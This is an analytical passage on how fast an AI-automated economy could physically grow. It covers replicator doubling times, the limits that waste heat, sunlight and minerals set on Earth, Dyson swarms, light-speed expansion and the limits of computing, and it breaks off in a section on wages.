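Some animal populations can double in days. Forethought gives the example of fruit flies, which grow from egg to adult in a week and can lay 100 eggs a day. If every egg survived, two flies could become 202 in eight days, a doubling time of just over a day. Rat populations take about six weeks to double in good conditions. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that robot populations might eventually double in days or weeks. They give less weight to bacteria, which can double within hours but may be too simple to build complex machines.

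Flies and rats show that something with a brain, senses and muscles can reproduce this quickly from common elements. They are weaker evidence about how fast an economy could double, because they eat food that other organisms have made. Their doubling times therefore leave out the work of collecting sunlight, which takes up much of the effort in a solar-powered industry. Algae collect their own sunlight, and the fastest double every couple of hours, but they can't generate electricity, hold up a large structure or send energy over long distances.

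Flies also produce only more flies. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that small replicators could multiply first and then switch to building larger machines, either by instinct or on instructions from AI. But nobody knows how to program a fly's brain the way we program a computer. Flies therefore show that fast copying is possible, but not that something that copies itself quickly could rebuild a modern economy.

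### Whether physics sets a minimum doubling time

Mehta and Kondev (2025), in *What do the fundamental constants of physics tell us about life?*, estimate the shortest doubling time for anything that reproduces by chemistry. In their fastest replicator, every molecule copies itself, so the doubling time is the number of chemical bonds in a molecule divided by the rate at which reactions can form them. For the protein-making machinery of a bacterium, which has about 7,400 such bonds, the doubling time is eight minutes if each reaction must cross an energy barrier of 0.5 electronvolts. The fastest known bacterium doubles in about ten minutes.

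The match is less impressive than it looks because the result depends heavily on the barrier. The formula gives ten seconds for a barrier of 0.4 electronvolts and about 3,000 years for a barrier of 1 electronvolt. Mehta and Kondev acknowledge that this sensitivity prevents a more precise prediction. The formula also doesn't apply to factories, where machines make parts nothing like themselves.

Other physicists have asked how much heat replication must produce. England (2012), in *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, starts from the rule that the less likely a process is to run backwards, the more entropy it must produce. Applied to replicators, this becomes

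$$\Delta s \ge \ln\frac{g}{\delta}$$

where Δ*s* is the entropy produced in making one copy, *g* is the rate of replication and δ is the rate at which a copy turns back into its ingredients. Faster or more durable replicators would therefore have to give off more heat. England estimated the chance of reversal for the bacterium *E. coli* from the time its protein bonds take to break down in water, about 600 years each. On that estimate, *E. coli* produces less than three times the minimum heat. Ruelle (2015), in *Biology and nonequilibrium*, derived the underlying relation again from different assumptions and judged it sound enough for England's argument about biology.

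Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, accepts the underlying physics but rejects its use here. Dead bacteria leave waste rather than turning back into sugar and oxygen. Dying is a different process from copying, so the rate of one doesn't limit the rate of the other. About one *E. coli* in 2,000 dies per generation. With that figure as δ, the minimum entropy production is tens of billions of times smaller than what the bacterium actually produces, which is too low to limit its growth in practice.

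Kolchinsky also shows that no replicator can both multiply and turn back into its ingredients at constant rates per individual. If copies easily fell apart into their ingredients without help, the ingredients would also form copies without help, and faster than existing copies could make them. *Thermodynamics of Darwinian selection in molecular replicators* (2021) derives a limit for replicators in a vessel with a constant flow through it. England's limit applies to a different situation, so this one can't replace it.

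Kolchinsky's argument is stronger, but the dispute hardly matters for industrial growth, because neither version of the thermodynamics rules out an industry that doubles in weeks. In England's formula, the minimum heat depends on speed only through its logarithm, so halving the 20 minutes that *E. coli* takes to divide would raise that minimum by less than 2%.

### Smaller machines and nanotechnology

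Small things can reproduce faster partly because they have more surface for their mass, so they can take in materials more quickly. A cutting tool moving at a given speed also crosses a part one-fifth as long in a fifth of the time. If every step sped up like this, a one-fifth-scale version of an industry that doubles in a year would double in about ten weeks. But furnaces and electric motors don't speed up this way, and the miniature industry would eventually have to build full-sized goods.

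The limit of this process is nanotechnology, Forethought's last stage of industrial growth, in which molecular-scale machines build a wide range of larger structures. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doubling. Their final stage is atomically precise manufacturing, which controls where each atom goes.

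Binder argues that the need to store and move energy would slow the growth of even these machines. The strength of chemical bonds limits how much energy a kilogram of battery can hold, however precisely its atoms are arranged, and long power lines still need a lot of metal. A nanotechnological economy that stored power overnight and sent it across a country would therefore still take weeks to double. If it did everything where the sunlight fell, the thickness of its solar film would set the limit, and it could double in several days if energy were the only constraint. It is also unknown whether machines that small could build everything an economy needs, because nobody has yet made one that could be used to find out.

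## Limits on Earth: heat, sunlight and minerals

If energy use grows as fast as physical output, the sunlight that reaches Earth allows about 13 more doublings. An economy would reach that limit in about 13 years if it doubled every year, or about 13 months if it doubled every month. Waste heat and shortages of some minerals would cause trouble sooner.

### Counting the doublings

The world's energy supply passed 600 exajoules in 2025, 1.7% more than in 2024, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026). Spread over the year, that is about 1.9 × 10¹³ watts, or 19 terawatts (TW). NASA's CERES project tracks the energy that enters and leaves the top of the atmosphere. For incoming sunlight, Loeb (2026), in *State of CERES*, gives an average of 340 watts per square metre, counting the night side and the poles. Over Earth's whole surface this comes to 1.7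 × 10¹⁷ watts. The number of doublings left is

$$\log_2\frac{1.7\times10^{17}}{1.9\times10^{13}} \approx 13$$

At 2025's growth rate, 13 doublings would take about 540 years. An error of a factor of two in the data would add or remove only one doubling.

Nachtrieb and Smith also get 13 doublings in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026). They add that Earth would reach the boiling point of water in 67 years if energy demand grew by 15% a year, the recent growth rate of AI's electricity use. But this applies AI's growth rate to all energy use from the start. AI used only 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, and growth from that smaller base would take roughly 40 years longer to reach the same temperature.

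Clouds and air stop about half of incoming sunlight before it reaches the ground, and solar cells convert only part of the rest. Binder's thin solar film delivers 40 watts per square metre at a sunny site. If it did so everywhere, covering all land with it would supply about 6,000 TW, which is 8.3 doublings from today's energy use. Covering the oceans as well would bring the total to ten doublings, and cells twice as efficient would add one more.

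The researcher Carl Shulman uses a similar range in *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* (Wiblin and Harris, 2024). Harvesting 5% or 10% of the sunlight that reaches Earth would provide about a million watts per person, compared with 2,300 today. He notes that most sunlight falls on oceans and Antarctica, and that a rich society might choose to leave the oceans empty.

### How extra heat warms a planet

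Nearly all the energy people use becomes heat, however efficiently they use it. Light from a lamp warms the walls, and a moving car warms the air, the road and its own brakes. Because space is a vacuum, Earth can lose this heat only by radiating it as infrared light. The amount radiated rises with the fourth power of temperature, measured from absolute zero.

Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, set the heat Earth gains equal to the heat it loses. Let *F* be the sunlight absorbed per square metre, *Q* the heat added by energy use and *T* the surface temperature. Then

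$$F + Q = \tau\sigma T^4$$

where σ is a physical constant and τ accounts for the greenhouse effect, which lets only part of the surface's radiation escape. If the temperature without added heat is *T*₀, dividing one balance by the other gives

$$\frac{T}{T_0} = \left(1+\frac{Q}{F}\right)^{1/4} \qquad\text{so, for small } Q,\qquad \Delta T \approx \frac{T_0}{4}\,\frac{Q}{F}$$

Releasing heat equal to 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs raises its absolute temperature by a quarter of 1%. Seen from space, Earth radiates like an object at 255 kelvins, which gives a warming of about 0.6 °C. Using the average surface temperature of 288 kelvins instead gives 0.7 °C. The lower figure assumes that the greenhouse effect always adds the same number of degrees, and the higher one assumes that it always traps the same fraction of the radiation.

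Earth absorbs 242 watts of sunlight per square metre, according to Loeb. One per cent of that is 2.4 watts per square metre, or about 1,240 TW across the planet. This is 65 times present energy use, a level that energy use would reach after six doublings.

The estimate leaves out feedbacks. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat, and melting ice exposes darker ground, which absorbs more sunlight. Present-day warming gives a rough idea of how much these feedbacks matter. Balbi and Lingam cite an estimate that human greenhouse warming amounts to 2.7 watts per square metre, slightly more than the waste heat six doublings from now. Human-caused warming reached 1.37 °C in 2025, according to Earth System Science Data's *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (2026), and the planet still absorbs 1.25 watts per square metre more than it radiates, so it will keep warming. Waste heat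 after six doublings would probably warm Earth by about 2 °C eventually, on top of the warming from greenhouse gases.

Each further doubling roughly doubles the warming. Balbi and Lingam use 6 °C as one danger threshold, because ecological models suggest a rapid rise of that size could make biodiversity collapse worldwide. At 12 °C, large regions would become too hot for humans and most other mammals. *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2018) puts the power needed for 12 °C at 2.2 × 10¹⁶ watts, about ten doublings from today. At around 42 °C of warming, Earth could start losing its water to space.

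Nachtrieb and Smith's figures imply that boiling would occur after 14.4 doublings. These figures leave out the greenhouse effect, which would make boiling occur about one doubling earlier.

Earth would take time to reach these temperatures because the oceans warm slowly. Heating their top 70 metres by 1 °C takes about 10²³ joules. Absorbing this heat would delay 12 °C of warming by about one year if the economy doubles every year, and by about four months if it doubles every month. In the monthly case, when the planet had warmed by 12 °C, the economy would already be using enough power to eventually heat the surface past 100 °C. Anyone relying on temperature measurements would learn of the problem very late, and stopping growth at that point would not stop the warming unless energy use also fell.

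### Why solar power on the ground adds less heat

Nuclear plants release energy that would otherwise have stayed in atoms, so all of it is new heat. Shulman says that with too many nuclear plants "eventually the oceans would boil". Heat would become a limit before fuel ran out. Nachtrieb and Smith's estimate of the deuterium in seawater implies that fusion could power an economy that doubles yearly for about 34 doublings.

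Power beamed down from space also adds heat, as *Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society* (2014) explains, because the sunlight would otherwise have missed Earth. Sunlight that strikes the ground would mostly have turned into heat there anyway. A solar panel adds heat only if it reflects less light than the surface it covers. For each unit of electricity, the added heat is

$$\frac{a_{\text{ground}}-a_{\text{panel}}}{\eta}$$

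where *a* is the fraction of light reflected and η is the panel's efficiency. The table assumes panels that reflect 10% of the light and convert 25% of it into electricity, and nuclear plants that convert a third of their heat.

| Source of one unit of electricity | Heat added |
|---|---|
| Nuclear plant | 3 units |
| Power beamed from space | Slightly more than 1 unit |
| Panels on pale desert that reflects 35% | 1 unit |
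| Panels on grassland that reflects 20% | 0.4 units |
| Panels on open sea that reflects 6% | −0.2 units |

In a bright desert, the advantage over space power nearly disappears. At sea, the panels would slightly cool the planet.

Balbi and Lingam calculate that solar power could add as little as 30% of the heat that nuclear energy would. That figure assumes perfectly black, perfectly efficient panels. It also uses the reflectivity of Earth as a whole, which comes mostly from clouds that panels on the ground would not remove.

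If land reflects about 22% of the light that reaches it, covering all of it with solar panels would warm Earth by roughly 2 °C before feedbacks. Nuclear plants that supplied the same 6,000 TW of electricity as the panels would warm Earth by about 10 °C.

People could offset waste heat by reflecting more sunlight, for example with pale roofs or particles in the upper atmosphere. But even if they blocked all sunlight, Earth at its present temperature could radiate only about 241 watts per square metre. Energy use would reach that level after 12.7 doublings, so blocking the sunlight would delay the heat limit very little.

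### Which minerals run short

Binder compares the materials in his solar power system with known supplies. Reserves are deposits that companies could mine profitably today, and resources also include deposits that may become worth mining. All figures are in millions of tonnes.

| Element | Needed for 100 TW | Needed for 1,000 TW | Needed to cover all land | Reserves | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
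| Caesium | 0.31 | 3.1 | 18.3 | 0.19 at most | no figure |
| Iodine | 9.1 | 90.8 | 541 | 6.3 | at least 90,000 |
| Tin | 1.2 | 12.4 | 73.9 | 6.0 | no figure |
| Nickel | 25.9 | 259 | 1,546 | 140 | at least 350 |
| Copper | 88.4 | 884 | 5,269 | 980 | 1,500 |
| Lead | 6.1 | 60.6 | 361 | 95 | at least 2,000 |
| Iron | 2,751 | 27,512 | 163,971 | 87,000 | at least 260,000 |

The film's light-absorbing layers contain caesium and iodine, and the amounts needed would exceed reserves of both at 60 to 70 TW, less than two doublings above today's energy use. Seawater contains plenty of iodine, but extracting it costs more. Caesium is harder to get from other sources, but Binder expects designs without it to be possible.

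Solar panels for 1,000 TW, or one petawatt, would require twice the known reserves of tin. They would also require more nickel than current reserves hold, though less than total nickel resources. Covering all land with panels would take three and a half times the known copper resources. By Binder's figures, copper resources would run out at about 1,700 TW, when panels covered less than a third of the land, although he writes that copper would become a constraint only after they covered most of it.

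Copper is probably the easiest of these metals to replace, because it is used mainly to carry current. Aluminium can do the same and is far more abundant, although cables and windings would have to be thicker. Nickel goes mainly into batteries, so a grid that needed less storage would need less nickel.

Shulman points out that better mining has so far kept shortages from lasting, by making poorer ores usable. An economy with abundant energy could use much poorer ores still, though it would spend more of its energy crushing rock. But the table covers only the power system, and the machines that use the power would need metals too. The film also lasts only about a year, so the stocks would suffice only if robots recovered nearly all the material from worn-out sections.

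### Whether economic growth ends with energy growth

The physicist Thomas Murphy argues in *Limits to economic growth* (Murphy, 2022) that a limit on energy eventually limits the whole economy. He calculates that if energy use kept growing by 2.3% a year, or tenfold per century, it would exceed all the sunlight reaching Earth in just over 400 years. If physical activity made up half of the economy at that point and stopped growing, while total output kept growing at the same rate, its share would fall to 5% after a century and 0.5% after two.

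Food, energy and materials would then cost almost nothing compared with income, even though everybody needs them and nobody can produce more. Murphy considers this absurd, because one person could buy the entire supply and raise the price. He argues that prices of scarce necessities would instead stop falling relative to income, and the rest of the economy could then no longer grow.

The single-buyer example is weaker than it sounds. If eight billion people had equal incomes, one person could afford the whole supply only once its cost fell to an eight-billionth of the economy. That would take 32 doublings after physical growth stopped, or nearly 1,000 years at 2.3% annual growth. The argument about prices is stronger, because it is the weak-link argument with energy and food as the weak links.

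The usual reply is that GDP measures value, which can grow without using more energy. A better medicine may take no more energy to make than a worse one. Shulman expects the supply of thinking to grow by a factor of millions while energy grows a hundredfold or a thousandfold, making a lawyer's time extremely cheap compared with a piece of toast.

Shulman expects people to spend a growing share of their money on the goods whose output grows most slowly. Measured growth would then slow towards the growth rate of those goods, even if people were much better off. *Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth* (2020) concludes that heat will cap the size of the economy unless GDP can grow with little increase in energy use.

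Murphy also gives a milder scenario in which non-physical activities can grow to 75% of the economy. If they start at half, total output can double once more. If they could reach 99%, output could double 5.6 times, and at 99.9%, nine times. Nine doublings take more than 270 years at 2.3% a year, so the reply to Murphy matters a great deal at today's speed, but they take only nine years if the economy doubles every year.

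### How many doublings efficiency could supply

Over the past 75 years, energy demand rose sixfold and the world economy grew 14-fold, according to the Energy Institute. Those are 2.6 doublings of energy and 3.8 of output. The 1.2-doubling difference came from using less energy per unit of output, partly through better machines and partly through a shift towards services.

How well the past predicts savings in energy per unit of output depends on whether they come with time or with economic growth. If they come with time, at the 1.1% a year that Murphy finds in the historical record, they would supply a fifth of a doubling of output in 13 years and almost nothing in 13 months. If they come with growth, and keep supplying a third of all doublings of output, 13 doublings of energy use would support 19 doublings of output. Energy use per unit of output would then have to fall more than 70-fold.

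Most physical processes, including those in furnaces, vehicles and mines, have far less room to improve than computing. Electric motors are already 80% to 90% efficient, and Murphy puts LED lamps within a factor of three of the theoretical limit for white light. The best iron and aluminium plants also have little left to gain. The largest remaining saving is in energy supply, where two-thirds of the total is lost as heat, mainly because engines and power stations burn fuel. Eliminating that loss would triple the useful energy, which is 1.6 doublings. Murphy expects much less than a tenfold efficiency gain in most uses, and even a tenfold gain would be only 3.3 doublings.

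Efficiency could therefore delay the limits by one to three years if the economy doubles every year, or by one to three months if it doubles every month. The table does not include this delay, and its times start when growth reaches the stated speed. The mineral limits apply to Binder's solar design, and the warming limits apply to energy from nuclear plants or from space. The warming figures also leave out feedbacks and the delay caused by the oceans.

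| Limit | Energy use (TW) | Years at one doubling a year, or months at one a month | Years at 2025's growth of 1.7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium and iodine reserves run out | 60–70 | 2 | 75 |
| Tin reserves run out | 480 | 4.7 | 190 |
| Waste heat reaches 1% of absorbed sunlight | 1,240 | 6.0 | 250 |
| Known copper resources run out | 1,700 | 6.5 | 270 |
| Solar film covers all land | 6,000 | 8.3 | 340 |
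| Waste heat warms Earth by 6 °C | 10,600 | 9.1 | 375 |
| Waste heat warms Earth by 12 °C | 22,000 | 10.2 | 420 |
| Earth may start to lose its water | 89,000 | 12.2 | 500 |
| Energy use equals all sunlight reaching Earth | 174,000 | 13.2 | 540 |
| Average surface temperature reaches 100 °C | 224,000 | 13.5 | 555 |

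## Limits beyond Earth: sunlight, the speed of light and the number of atoms

An economy that outgrew Earth could collect the sunlight that misses the planet, and later the light of other stars. In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky uses the number of atoms in the galaxy to set an outer limit on such growth. He concludes that an economy could double every year for at most about 250 years, or every month for at most about 20 years. Both figures are far too high, mainly because nobody could reach more than a tiny part of the galaxy in that time.

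### Counting atoms

The argument comes from Hanson, who wrote in *Limits To Growth* that familiar growth rates can't last another ten thousand years. People will eventually know every useful way to arrange atoms, and the speed of light limits how many atoms they can reach. Karnofsky adds the arithmetic. A high estimate of the Milky Way's mass is 4.5 × 10¹² times the Sun's. If all of it were hydrogen, the lightest element, the number of atoms would be

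$$\frac{4.5\times10^{12}\times 2\times10^{30}\text{ kg}}{1.67\times10^{-27}\text{ kg}} \approx 5.4\times10^{69}$$

or just under 10⁷⁰. An economy that grows by 2% a year becomes 3 × 10⁷⁰ times larger in 8,200 years, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's. At one doubling a year, 250 years multiply output by 1.8 × 10⁷⁵. At one a month, 20 years multiply it by 1.8 × 10⁷².

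A better count of the atoms hardly changes these dates. Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, use a third of that mass and treat only 6.5% of it as ordinary matter. That leaves about 10⁶⁸ atoms, so growth would reach the limit five or six doublings sooner.

Distance matters much more. Karnofsky points out that nobody could leave the galaxy within 8,200 years, but his limits for faster growth still count all of its atoms. Most of those atoms would be out of reach in 20 years, because the Milky Way is about 100,000 light-years across and even light would travel only 20 light-years in that time.

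Energy would run out before atoms did. Karnofsky cites a calculation in which energy use grows by 2.3% a year and exceeds the output of all the stars in our galaxy within 2,500 years.

### The Sun's whole output

The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, according to Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*. Compared with the 19 TW that people use now, the number of doublings left is

$$\log_2\frac{3.8\times10^{26}}{1.9\times10^{13}} \approx 44$$

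Energy use would match the Sun's output after 44 doublings. That would take 44 years if it doubled every year, or three years and eight months if it doubled every month. At 2025's growth rate, it would take about 1,800 years. The sunlight that reaches Earth is enough for the first 13 doublings, so going into space allows 31 more.

In principle, an economy could go further by removing hydrogen from the Sun and fusing it faster than the Sun does. Fusion turns about 0.7% of hydrogen's mass into energy, so the whole Sun would yield roughly 10⁴⁵ joules. An economy that doubled its energy use every year would use all of that energy within 80 years, so consuming the Sun would extend its growth by only 36 years.

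### Taking Mercury apart

Armstrong and Sandberg describe how self-copying machines could collect most of the Sun's light. The machines would use material from Mercury to build a Dyson swarm, a vast number of separate mirrors and generators orbiting the Sun. They would start with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface. The panels would power machines that mine rock and launch it into space, where other machines would turn it into collectors. The collectors would beam energy back to Mercury, so the machines there could mine and launch the next batch of rock faster.

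Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the collectors deliver a third of the sunlight they catch and that a tenth of this energy goes into lifting rock. Half of the rock is usable, and turning it into working collectors takes five years. Mercury is gone after 31 years, with most of the mass leaving in the last four. (The six hours in the title are how long the finished swarm would need to power the launch of probes to every reachable galaxy.)

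The five-year wait accounts for nearly all of that time. A kilogram of collector at Mercury's distance from the Sun would deliver about 770 watts, enough to lift the rock for its replacement in about three days. Growing from one square kilometre to a complete swarm takes 55 doublings. If the last collectors start work five years after the last rock leaves, the whole project takes 36 years, or about eight months per doubling.

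Heat could make disassembling Mercury much slower. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* calculates that the planet's surface would reach 97,000 kelvins if it received the Sun's full output, while the most heat-resistant known material melts at around 4,000 kelvins. At that temperature, Mercury can radiate only about 10²¹ watts. Even if lifting the rock produced just one joule of waste heat for every joule of useful work, removing the whole planet at 4,000 kelvins would take more than 50 years. At 2,000 kelvins, where the rock starts to melt, it would take about 850 years.

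But a swarm may not need the whole planet. Armstrong and Sandberg allow enough material for iron half a millimetre thick, although they expect the collectors to be mostly film a thousandth of a millimetre thick, held up by struts. The film alone would have about 0.1% of Mercury's mass. At 2,000 kelvins, machines could lift enough rock for it in about three years. The asteroid belt contains about seven times the film's mass, spread over many small bodies that lose heat more easily. Heat therefore rules out dismantling Mercury in 31 years, but not collecting most of the Sun's light within decades.

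The power a Dyson swarm could supply depends heavily on machines that copy themselves this fast. *Review and viability of a Dyson Swarm* describes a more modest swarm of 5.5 billion satellites around Mars, which would supply 18.35 TW within fifty years of the start of construction. That equals the world's power consumption in 2019, so it would allow about one doubling of today's energy use. Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm would deliver about seven trillion times as much power.

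### Travel between planets

Monthly doubling would become hard to sustain well before industry used all the Sun's light, because equipment takes months to travel between planets. The most fuel-efficient trip from Earth to Mars lasts about eight and a half months. If every new machine had to make that trip before starting work, an industry that could otherwise double every month would take just over four months to double. The launch window for the trip also opens only about every 26 months, long enough for an economy doubling every month to grow 67 million-fold.

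Colonies could avoid most of this delay by copying themselves from local rock and sunlight. But a 1,000-tonne factory that doubled every month would use up a billion-tonne asteroid in 20 months. After that, half of all the equipment would need a new site every month, because each doubling makes as much equipment as already exists.

Faster ships would shorten the trips but need much more energy. At 100 kilometres a second, a ship could cross the width of Mercury's orbit in 13 days. Reaching that speed would take 5 billion joules per kilogram, and slowing down again would take more. One of Armstrong and Sandberg's heavier collectors would need two and a half months to generate enough energy to bring its own mass up to that speed. A thin-film collector would need much less time, but factories and computers can't be that light. Growth would probably slow to a doubling every few months once most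 new equipment had to travel between planets. These delays would matter less to an economy that doubled yearly.

### Expanding at the speed of light

Beyond the solar system, the speed of light limits growth directly. An economy that expands in all directions at light speed *c* can reach a volume of

$$V = \frac{4\pi}{3}c^3t^3$$

after *t* years. For this volume to double, the time since the start must rise by a factor of the cube root of 2, or 1.26. The next doubling therefore takes 0.26*t*, and each takes longer than the last.

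| Time since expansion began | Time for the reachable volume to double again |
|---|---|
| 3.8 months | 1 month |
| 3.8 years | 1 year |
| 87 years | 22.7 years (as long as the world economy takes at 3.1% growth) |
| 1,000 years | 260 years |
| 10,000 years | 2,600 years |

After roughly four years, the territory within reach can no longer double every year. Even a ship travelling at light speed would not yet have reached the nearest star, which is 4.2 light-years away. After 87 years, territory grows more slowly than the world economy does today. Slower ships reach less space, but the doubling times in the table stay the same if the ships' speed is constant.

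Stars are unevenly spread, so the first few would bring sudden jumps in available energy. Alpha Centauri's two Sun-like stars together shine about twice as brightly as the Sun, so reaching them would triple the energy supply, a one-time gain of 1.6 doublings.

Near the Sun there is about one star for every 250 cubic light-years, so a sphere 250 light-years in radius holds about 260,000 stars. If they were all as bright as the Sun, which most are not, they would add 18 doublings to the 44 the Sun allows. Energy use could therefore double about 62 times in 250 years, while Karnofsky's limit allows 250 doublings in that time. In 20 years, light-speed ships could reach about 130 stars, which would allow a total of 51 doublings instead of 240.

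Sandberg and Manheim conclude that long-run growth can be at most polynomial, with output rising as a fixed power of time. Exponential growth at any constant rate would eventually exceed that limit. The power would fall from three to two for a while because the Milky Way is a flat disc. Ships would need at least 60,000 years to reach its far side, and the next large galaxy is much further away.

The expansion of the universe sets a final limit by carrying distant galaxies out of reach. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that probes launched at 99% of light speed could reach about 4 billion galaxies. If each galaxy had 100 billion Sun-like stars, today's energy use would have to double about 113 times to match their combined output. An economy whose energy use doubled every year would get to that level in about 113 years, but the probes would take billions of years to reach all the galaxies.

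### Whether value needs matter

Caplan makes the strongest objection to counting atoms or watts in his 2009 reply to Hanson on Econlib: "Economics is about value, not matter." He asks why growth of 1% or even 10% a year couldn't continue forever inside simulations if people accept virtual goods in place of real ones. He adds that everybody could rule a private utopia, and that the simulations wouldn't have to be accurate to the atom.

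Karnofsky, in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, accepts that this is possible and asks what it would involve. Suppose someone's best single second were worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year. A "perfect year", with every second that good, would be worth about 3 × 10⁷ times world output. If every atom in the galaxy were a person having a perfect year, the total would be 3 × 10⁷⁷ times today's output. Growth of 2% a year would reach that in about 9,000 years. Karnofsky gives 9,150 because he counted ten times too many seconds in a year. Yearly doubling would take 257 years and monthly doubling 21. After another 1,200 years at 2%, each atom's year would have to be worth 20 billion perfect years.

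Karnofsky doesn't consider this a proof, but he argues that nothing like present human life could be worth so much, so people would first have to discover what makes experiences valuable and how to arrange matter to produce them. He expects that once they knew, they would approach the best arrangement quickly instead of improving by 2% a year for thousands of years.

Sandberg and Manheim test the objection with increasingly generous assumptions about what the galaxy could produce over 100,000 years. They compare each total with $50 quadrillion, their upper estimate of what humanity could invest today. The last column shows their results as doublings.

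| What the galaxy becomes | Annual return | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, at its present price | 0.075% | 108 |
| 4 × 10⁴⁰ people who each produce $1 million a year | 0.08% | 116 |
| The same people, each producing today's gross world product every year | 0.1% | 143 |
| The same people, each producing 10¹⁰⁰ dollars a year | 0.3% | 428 |

Even the last row would support yearly doubling for only 428 years, or monthly doubling for 36.

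Sandberg and Manheim then argue that value of any kind is finite. Value affects decisions only through comparisons between possible states of the world. A limited region of space can hold only a limited amount of information, so it has finitely many possible states, and the best can be only finitely many steps above the worst. The argument also covers claims that one thing is infinitely better than another, such as a human life compared with any number of bananas. If the reachable universe can hold at most *M* bananas, valuing a life at *M* + 1 bananas leads to exactly the same choices. Someone could still reject the conclusion by rejecting current physics, and Sandberg and Manheim accept that they can't rule this out.

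The proof that value is finite does little to answer Caplan, because the limit is so high. Sandberg and Manheim estimate that the Milky Way could store at most 10¹³⁴ bits, enough to write a number with 3 × 10¹³³ digits. Growth of 2% a year for 100,000 years multiplies output by a number with only 861 digits. The storage limit therefore doesn't rule out such growth, and the case against it depends on Karnofsky's judgement about how much better an experience could be. The limits on energy and territory don't depend on that judgement, because they apply to physical output whatever people would pay for a simulation.

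### Room for better software and chips

Simulations and digital minds run on computers, which can improve without using more energy. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) roughly estimates how far they can improve. It measures progress in effective compute, where a tenfold gain in software efficiency counts the same as ten times as much hardware.

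For software, Forethought starts with the roughly 10²⁴ operations a human brain performs in a lifetime of learning. In March 2025 it projected that training GPT-6 would take 10²⁹ operations, so matching the brain's efficiency would be a 100,000-fold gain. Forethought thinks software could beat the brain by another factor of 10⁴ to 10¹⁰, because people spend little of their lives on focused study and evolution had to work within biological limits. The middle of that range gives a total gain of 10¹², or 40 doublings.

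Landauer's principle sets a firmer limit on the efficiency of chips. Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, so a joule is enough for at most about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures. Forethought assumes ten erasures per operation, which allows 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, compared with about 10¹³ today. It rounds the possible gain to a factor of a million, or 20 doublings. Present chip designs could improve only about 200-fold, or fewer than eight of those doublings. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, might go beyond Landauer's limit.

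Software and chips together could add about 60 doublings of effective compute to the 44 from the Sun's output. Forethought estimates that AI's share of electricity could perhaps also rise a hundredfold, which would add nearly seven more. The total would be about 111 doublings, enough for 111 years of yearly doubling or a little over nine years of monthly doubling. The software figure is by far the least certain, because it depends on how much better a learning system can be than a brain.

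Physicists have also calculated much higher limits. *The future of growth* quotes Seth Lloyd's estimate that a one-kilogram computer could perform at most 10⁵¹ operations a second, about 10⁴¹ times as many as an ordinary computer when he wrote. Lloyd calculated that computing power would reach such limits within 250 years if it kept doubling every two years. Krauss and Starkman, in *Universal Limits on Computation*, show that the accelerating expansion of the universe limits how much information any civilization can ever process. *Life, the Universe, and almost Everything* (2009) puts the maximum at 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits. Moore's law, the doubling of computing power every 18 to 24 months, would therefore end within 600 years, after about 400 doublings. At one doubling a year, this would take about 400 years.

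More computing would do little for goods that take mostly energy and materials. Their output could double only a few more times than the energy supply could. The gains from software could come early. Korinek and McKelvey's figures for 2025 imply that better algorithms and other quality improvements multiplied the output of AI computing seven- or eightfold in a year. At that pace, 40 doublings would take about 14 years, roughly as long as an economy doubling every year would take to outgrow the sunlight reaching Earth.

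## What people and governments would face at each speed

If energy use grew as fast as output, an economy that doubled every year would use more energy than Earth receives from the sun after about 13 years, and one that doubled every month would do so after about 13 months. Both could produce the same goods along the way, but monthly doubling would leave people a twelfth of the time to change jobs, move their savings, replace a government or negotiate a treaty.

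### Living standards

Giving everyone in the world a wealthy American's living standard would require more than ten times today's physical output, or at least 3.3 doublings. Those 3.3 doublings would take 75 years at 3.1% annual growth, three years and four months at one doubling a year, and a little over three months at one doubling a month. Binder expects this increase to take about a decade after full automation, because the first doublings are the slowest. In Binder's simulation with half of output reinvested, electricity would reach ten times today's level in just under nine years if every doubling after the second took 20 months.

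In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, Shulman looks further ahead, to a million watts per person, which is nearly nine doublings from today. If AI needed only the 20 watts a human brain uses, that would run 50,000 AI workers per person. At $100 an hour around the clock, their work would cost $44 billion a year for each person. But the hourly price would fall with such a large increase in supply, so the figure is a better guide to the amount of work done than to wealth. Today's hardware is also much less efficient than a brain. Shulman thinks an Nvidia H100 chip does about as many operations per second as a brain, but it draws up to 700 watts, so a million watts would run only about 1,400 of them.

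Human services would become more expensive relative to goods. Suppose a violin lesson costs as much as a pair of shoes, people keep spending the same share of their income on lessons, and the number of teachers stays the same. When the output of shoes doubles, a lesson costs two pairs. After ten doublings, it costs 1,024 pairs. People whose incomes have kept pace can still afford the same number of lessons, but no more, and others are priced out. This is the Baumol effect, which is how the weak-link problem shows up in prices.

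Economists often cite the Baumol effect as a reason to doubt explosive growth. Shulman replies that people would become very rich before the effect could stop growth. Shulman estimates that if AI can't improve something that makes up 1% of spending today, and its share rises to 99% because everything else has become so plentiful, people would by then consume at least a hundred times as much overall. The weak-link formula gives a hundredfold rise if the output of everything else has grown 10,000-fold, and a 32-fold rise, or five doublings, if it has grown a thousandfold.

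### Wages when computers can do any job

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out what people would earn once computers could do all valuable work. Computing here includes the energy and machines needed for physical jobs. Suppose the computing that could replace an hour of a plumber's work would otherwise produce goods worth $30. Nobody would pay the plumber more than $30, but a plumber is worth that much, because hiring one frees the computing for something else. In general, the wage for a skill *s* is

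$$W(s) = A\,C(s)$$

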